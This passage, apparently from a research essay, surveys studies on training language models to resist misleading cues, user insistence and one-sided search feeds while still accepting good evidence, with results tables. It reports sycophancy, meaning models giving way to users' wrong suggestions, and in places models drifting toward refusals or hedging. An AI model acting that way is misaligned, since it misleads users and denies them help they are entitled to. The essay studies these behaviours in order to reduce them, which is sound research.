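- A summary can keep the source's framing, for instance by reporting that a firm "restored" office attendance.
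- The office question has no fixed requirements like those in the shopping tasks, so the extractor would have to decide what matters.

Extraction would remove repetition and persuasive style. Removing repetition might help only a little, since five documents moved Usman's open-weight models almost as much as the full feed did. Removing style could help more. A strict extractor might return almost nothing from posts of general praise like Usman's, leaving the second model close to the answer it would give without them.

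The extractor could also list the facts for each option separately. An empty list under "remote-first" would show the gap before the decision, so the system could search for the missing side. A test of the whole design would run it on two opposite feeds and compare the final decisions. It would also need to plant a strong, relevant fact in each feed and check that it reaches the second model and changes its answer when it should.

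### Why ranking instructions does not help

Instruction-hierarchy training, one of the defences against prompt injection, rewards a model for obeying the more trusted source when instructions conflict. A post praising office collaboration contains no instruction, so it creates no such conflict. An agent told to recommend a work policy follows that instruction whether it answers office, hybrid or remote, so a reward for obedience does not favour any of the three. Applying the same ranking to evidence would not solve the problem either, because a web page that should have no authority to instruct the model may still contain the best available information about the user's question.

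### Training a model to disregard a cue

Consistency training comes closer to rewarding what is needed. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean question with a version in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. They train the model to respond to the second version with the response it gave to the clean question. In another variant, they train the model's internal activity to match across the two versions.

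When users suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 4B avoided following it 62.1% of the time before training on responses and 74.0% afterwards. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. The sycophancy tests did not include users who suggested the right answer, so they did not measure whether the models still accepted good suggestions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way might ignore too much, and that the method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt.

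That assumption is a problem when the model reads a feed. If the clean prompt is the office question with nothing to read, the training target is the answer the model gives without a feed, so the model learns to ignore its feed and keep whatever lean it started with. A developer could instead use the model's answer after it reads a balanced set as the target, but none of the studies cited here tried this.

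Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran the missing test with four consistency methods on two small models. They took questions that a model got wrong unaided and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount, with the two reductions never more than 7 percentage points apart.

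The hints were statements such as "I believe the answer is B", with no reasons given, so a model that ignores them may still be able to learn from evidence. But it has not learned to tell good hints from bad ones. Changing the training targets to reflect whether the hint was right mostly weakened the whole effect.

How well the training worked also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hints to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the wrong hints' influence. An agent usually receives search results after the user's question, so training with the material before the question might not protect it.

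### When resistance reduces learning

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a user insist on another answer, without evidence, when a model was right, and gave the model a note with evidence for the correct answer when it was wrong. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist insistence made it give way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 48.9 to 53.7 points less often when shown evidence. Training models both to resist insistence and to accept evidence helped, but a trade-off remained in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

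The two behaviours seem to depend on many of the same internal components. Ma and colleagues found this overlap, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* Directly editing a model's internal activity has the same problem. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes replacing part of that activity with activity from a run without the added text. This recovered 41% to 90% of the support that the right answer had lost to irrelevant text, but removed 45% to 87% of the benefit from helpful text.

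Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had more success by rewarding models both for resisting persuasion and for accepting it. They had two models argue about trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it gave a correct answer or led to more correct answers later in the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples of each behaviour.

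| Training of Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy when an argument pushed it from right to wrong | Accuracy when an argument pushed it from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the model only to resist misleading arguments almost eliminated its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't improve this model's accuracy under misleading arguments, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training the model both to resist misleading arguments and to accept corrections improved its performance on both.

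This training is of limited use for contested questions because of how the trained models decide. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of a smaller trained model's decisions to switch from only the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative. For trivia, the answer a model rates as more probable is often correct. But on office policy, the same rule would make a model that favours remote work resist a pro-office feed and accept a pro-remote one, regardless of the evidence in either.

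*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer to questions without agreed answers. It uses pairs of political requests and two rewards, one for treating both sides in a similar tone and one for helping equally with both. The model drifted towards hedging and refusals when trained with only the first reward, and argued uncritically for whatever the user requested when trained with only the second. Combining the rewards prevented both problems. The pairs vary what the user asks for, so they do not test what happens when the request stays the same and the documents lean one way.

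### Teaching a model when to trust

Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that ordinary training of this kind gives a model no way to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because the reward never depends on reliability. As they increased the weight on accepting corrections, Qwen2.5-7B went from following a reliable source 0% of the time to 97%, but its rejection rate for a source no better than chance fell from 85% to 0%.

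They therefore built examples in which the source states its reliability. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer A, which is odds of 4:1. If a source that is right 75% of the time gives answer B, its odds are 3:1, so the model should still favour A by 4:3. If the source is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9:1, so the model should switch to B. In general, the model should switch only when the source's reliability exceeds its own confidence.

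Before training, the model made the right choice 64% of the time. Explaining the rule in the prompt raised this to 72%, and training on the examples raised it to 84%. The model still updated properly after training because the training rewarded this directly. However, it relied on the figure in the source's own statement instead of a separate record of the source's accuracy, and it performed poorly when reliability was given as a count, such as 3 correct cases out of 4.

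Feeds do not normally state how reliable they are. A skew warning gives a rough indication, so a model trained in this way might use a warning better than the models tested so far. However, Yang and Yeung did not test one-sided feeds, and a reliability figure for one source does not show which posts a selector left out.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead taught models that a cue carries no information. They added cues such as "90% of people choose X" to questions and made the cues right exactly half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and penalise wrong answers that followed the cue. Qwen3-4B's accuracy under misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and it remained accurate when the cues were right.

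That could help with false claims about popularity, but in the training it was always sound to ignore the cue. In a real feed, the number of people reporting a problem may be informative. *Learning When Not to Listen* (2026) addresses a different part of the problem during pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Its method rewards predictions that stay stable when distant, irrelevant text changes, while still letting the model use distant text that matters. The method improved results on tests with long inputs, but it targets irrelevant text, and one-sided posts about office work are relevant to an office decision.

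### Retraining compared with a warning

The closest comparison between retraining and a warning comes from Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They wrote four versions of 1,000 questions, with no added text, a misleading cue, a correct cue or irrelevant text. The cues included search snippets, forum replies and notes from a teaching assistant. They trained the model on separate questions that it answered correctly until it saw a misleading cue. The training taught it to prefer the correct response equally often in all four versions.

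| Model and treatment | Right answers lost to a misleading cue | Accuracy with no added text | Accuracy with a correct cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untreated | 35.0% | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.3% | 92.8% | 96.5% |
| Training on misleading cues only | 19.1% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Training on all four versions | 16.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untreated | 31.5% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
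| Warning in the prompt | 21.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Training on misleading cues only | 23.3% | 70.9% | 56.4% |
| Training on all four versions | 20.6% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

The warning achieved about 90% of the reduction that balanced training did, and the remaining differences of 2.0 and 1.0 points are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Balanced training had a clearer advantage on questions with no added text, where the warning slightly lowered accuracy. Both treatments kept most of the benefit of correct cues, but after training on misleading cues alone, Llama did 14.5 points worse with a correct cue than with no cue.

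Prompts do not always compare so well with training. In experiments by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, a debiasing prompt cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ordinary two-option questions from 66.2% to 40.9%, while their training raised it to 80.8%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the prompt may have disrupted something basic, such as the answer format.

Sun and colleagues also tested the warning on an easier problem than a skewed feed. A single cue pointed to a wrong answer, and they counted only questions that the model could already answer, so it could succeed by relying on its own knowledge, as in the earlier tests of misinformation warnings. If a model instead reads fifty accurate posts that all favour one side, there is no false statement for it to reject.

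None of the studies cited here compares retraining with balanced input or a skew warning on the same one-sided feeds. The case for retraining is therefore indirect, inferred from evidence that reminders only partly work and that balancing sometimes leaves a slant. A direct test would give the original and retrained models the same pair of opposite feeds, with and without each defence, and would include strong evidence that ought to change the answer.

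Like a warning, retraining cannot supply missing documents. At most, it could teach the model to notice the gap and then search, lower its confidence or tell the user what is missing. The methods described here mainly reward the final answer, so they do little to train these behaviours directly.
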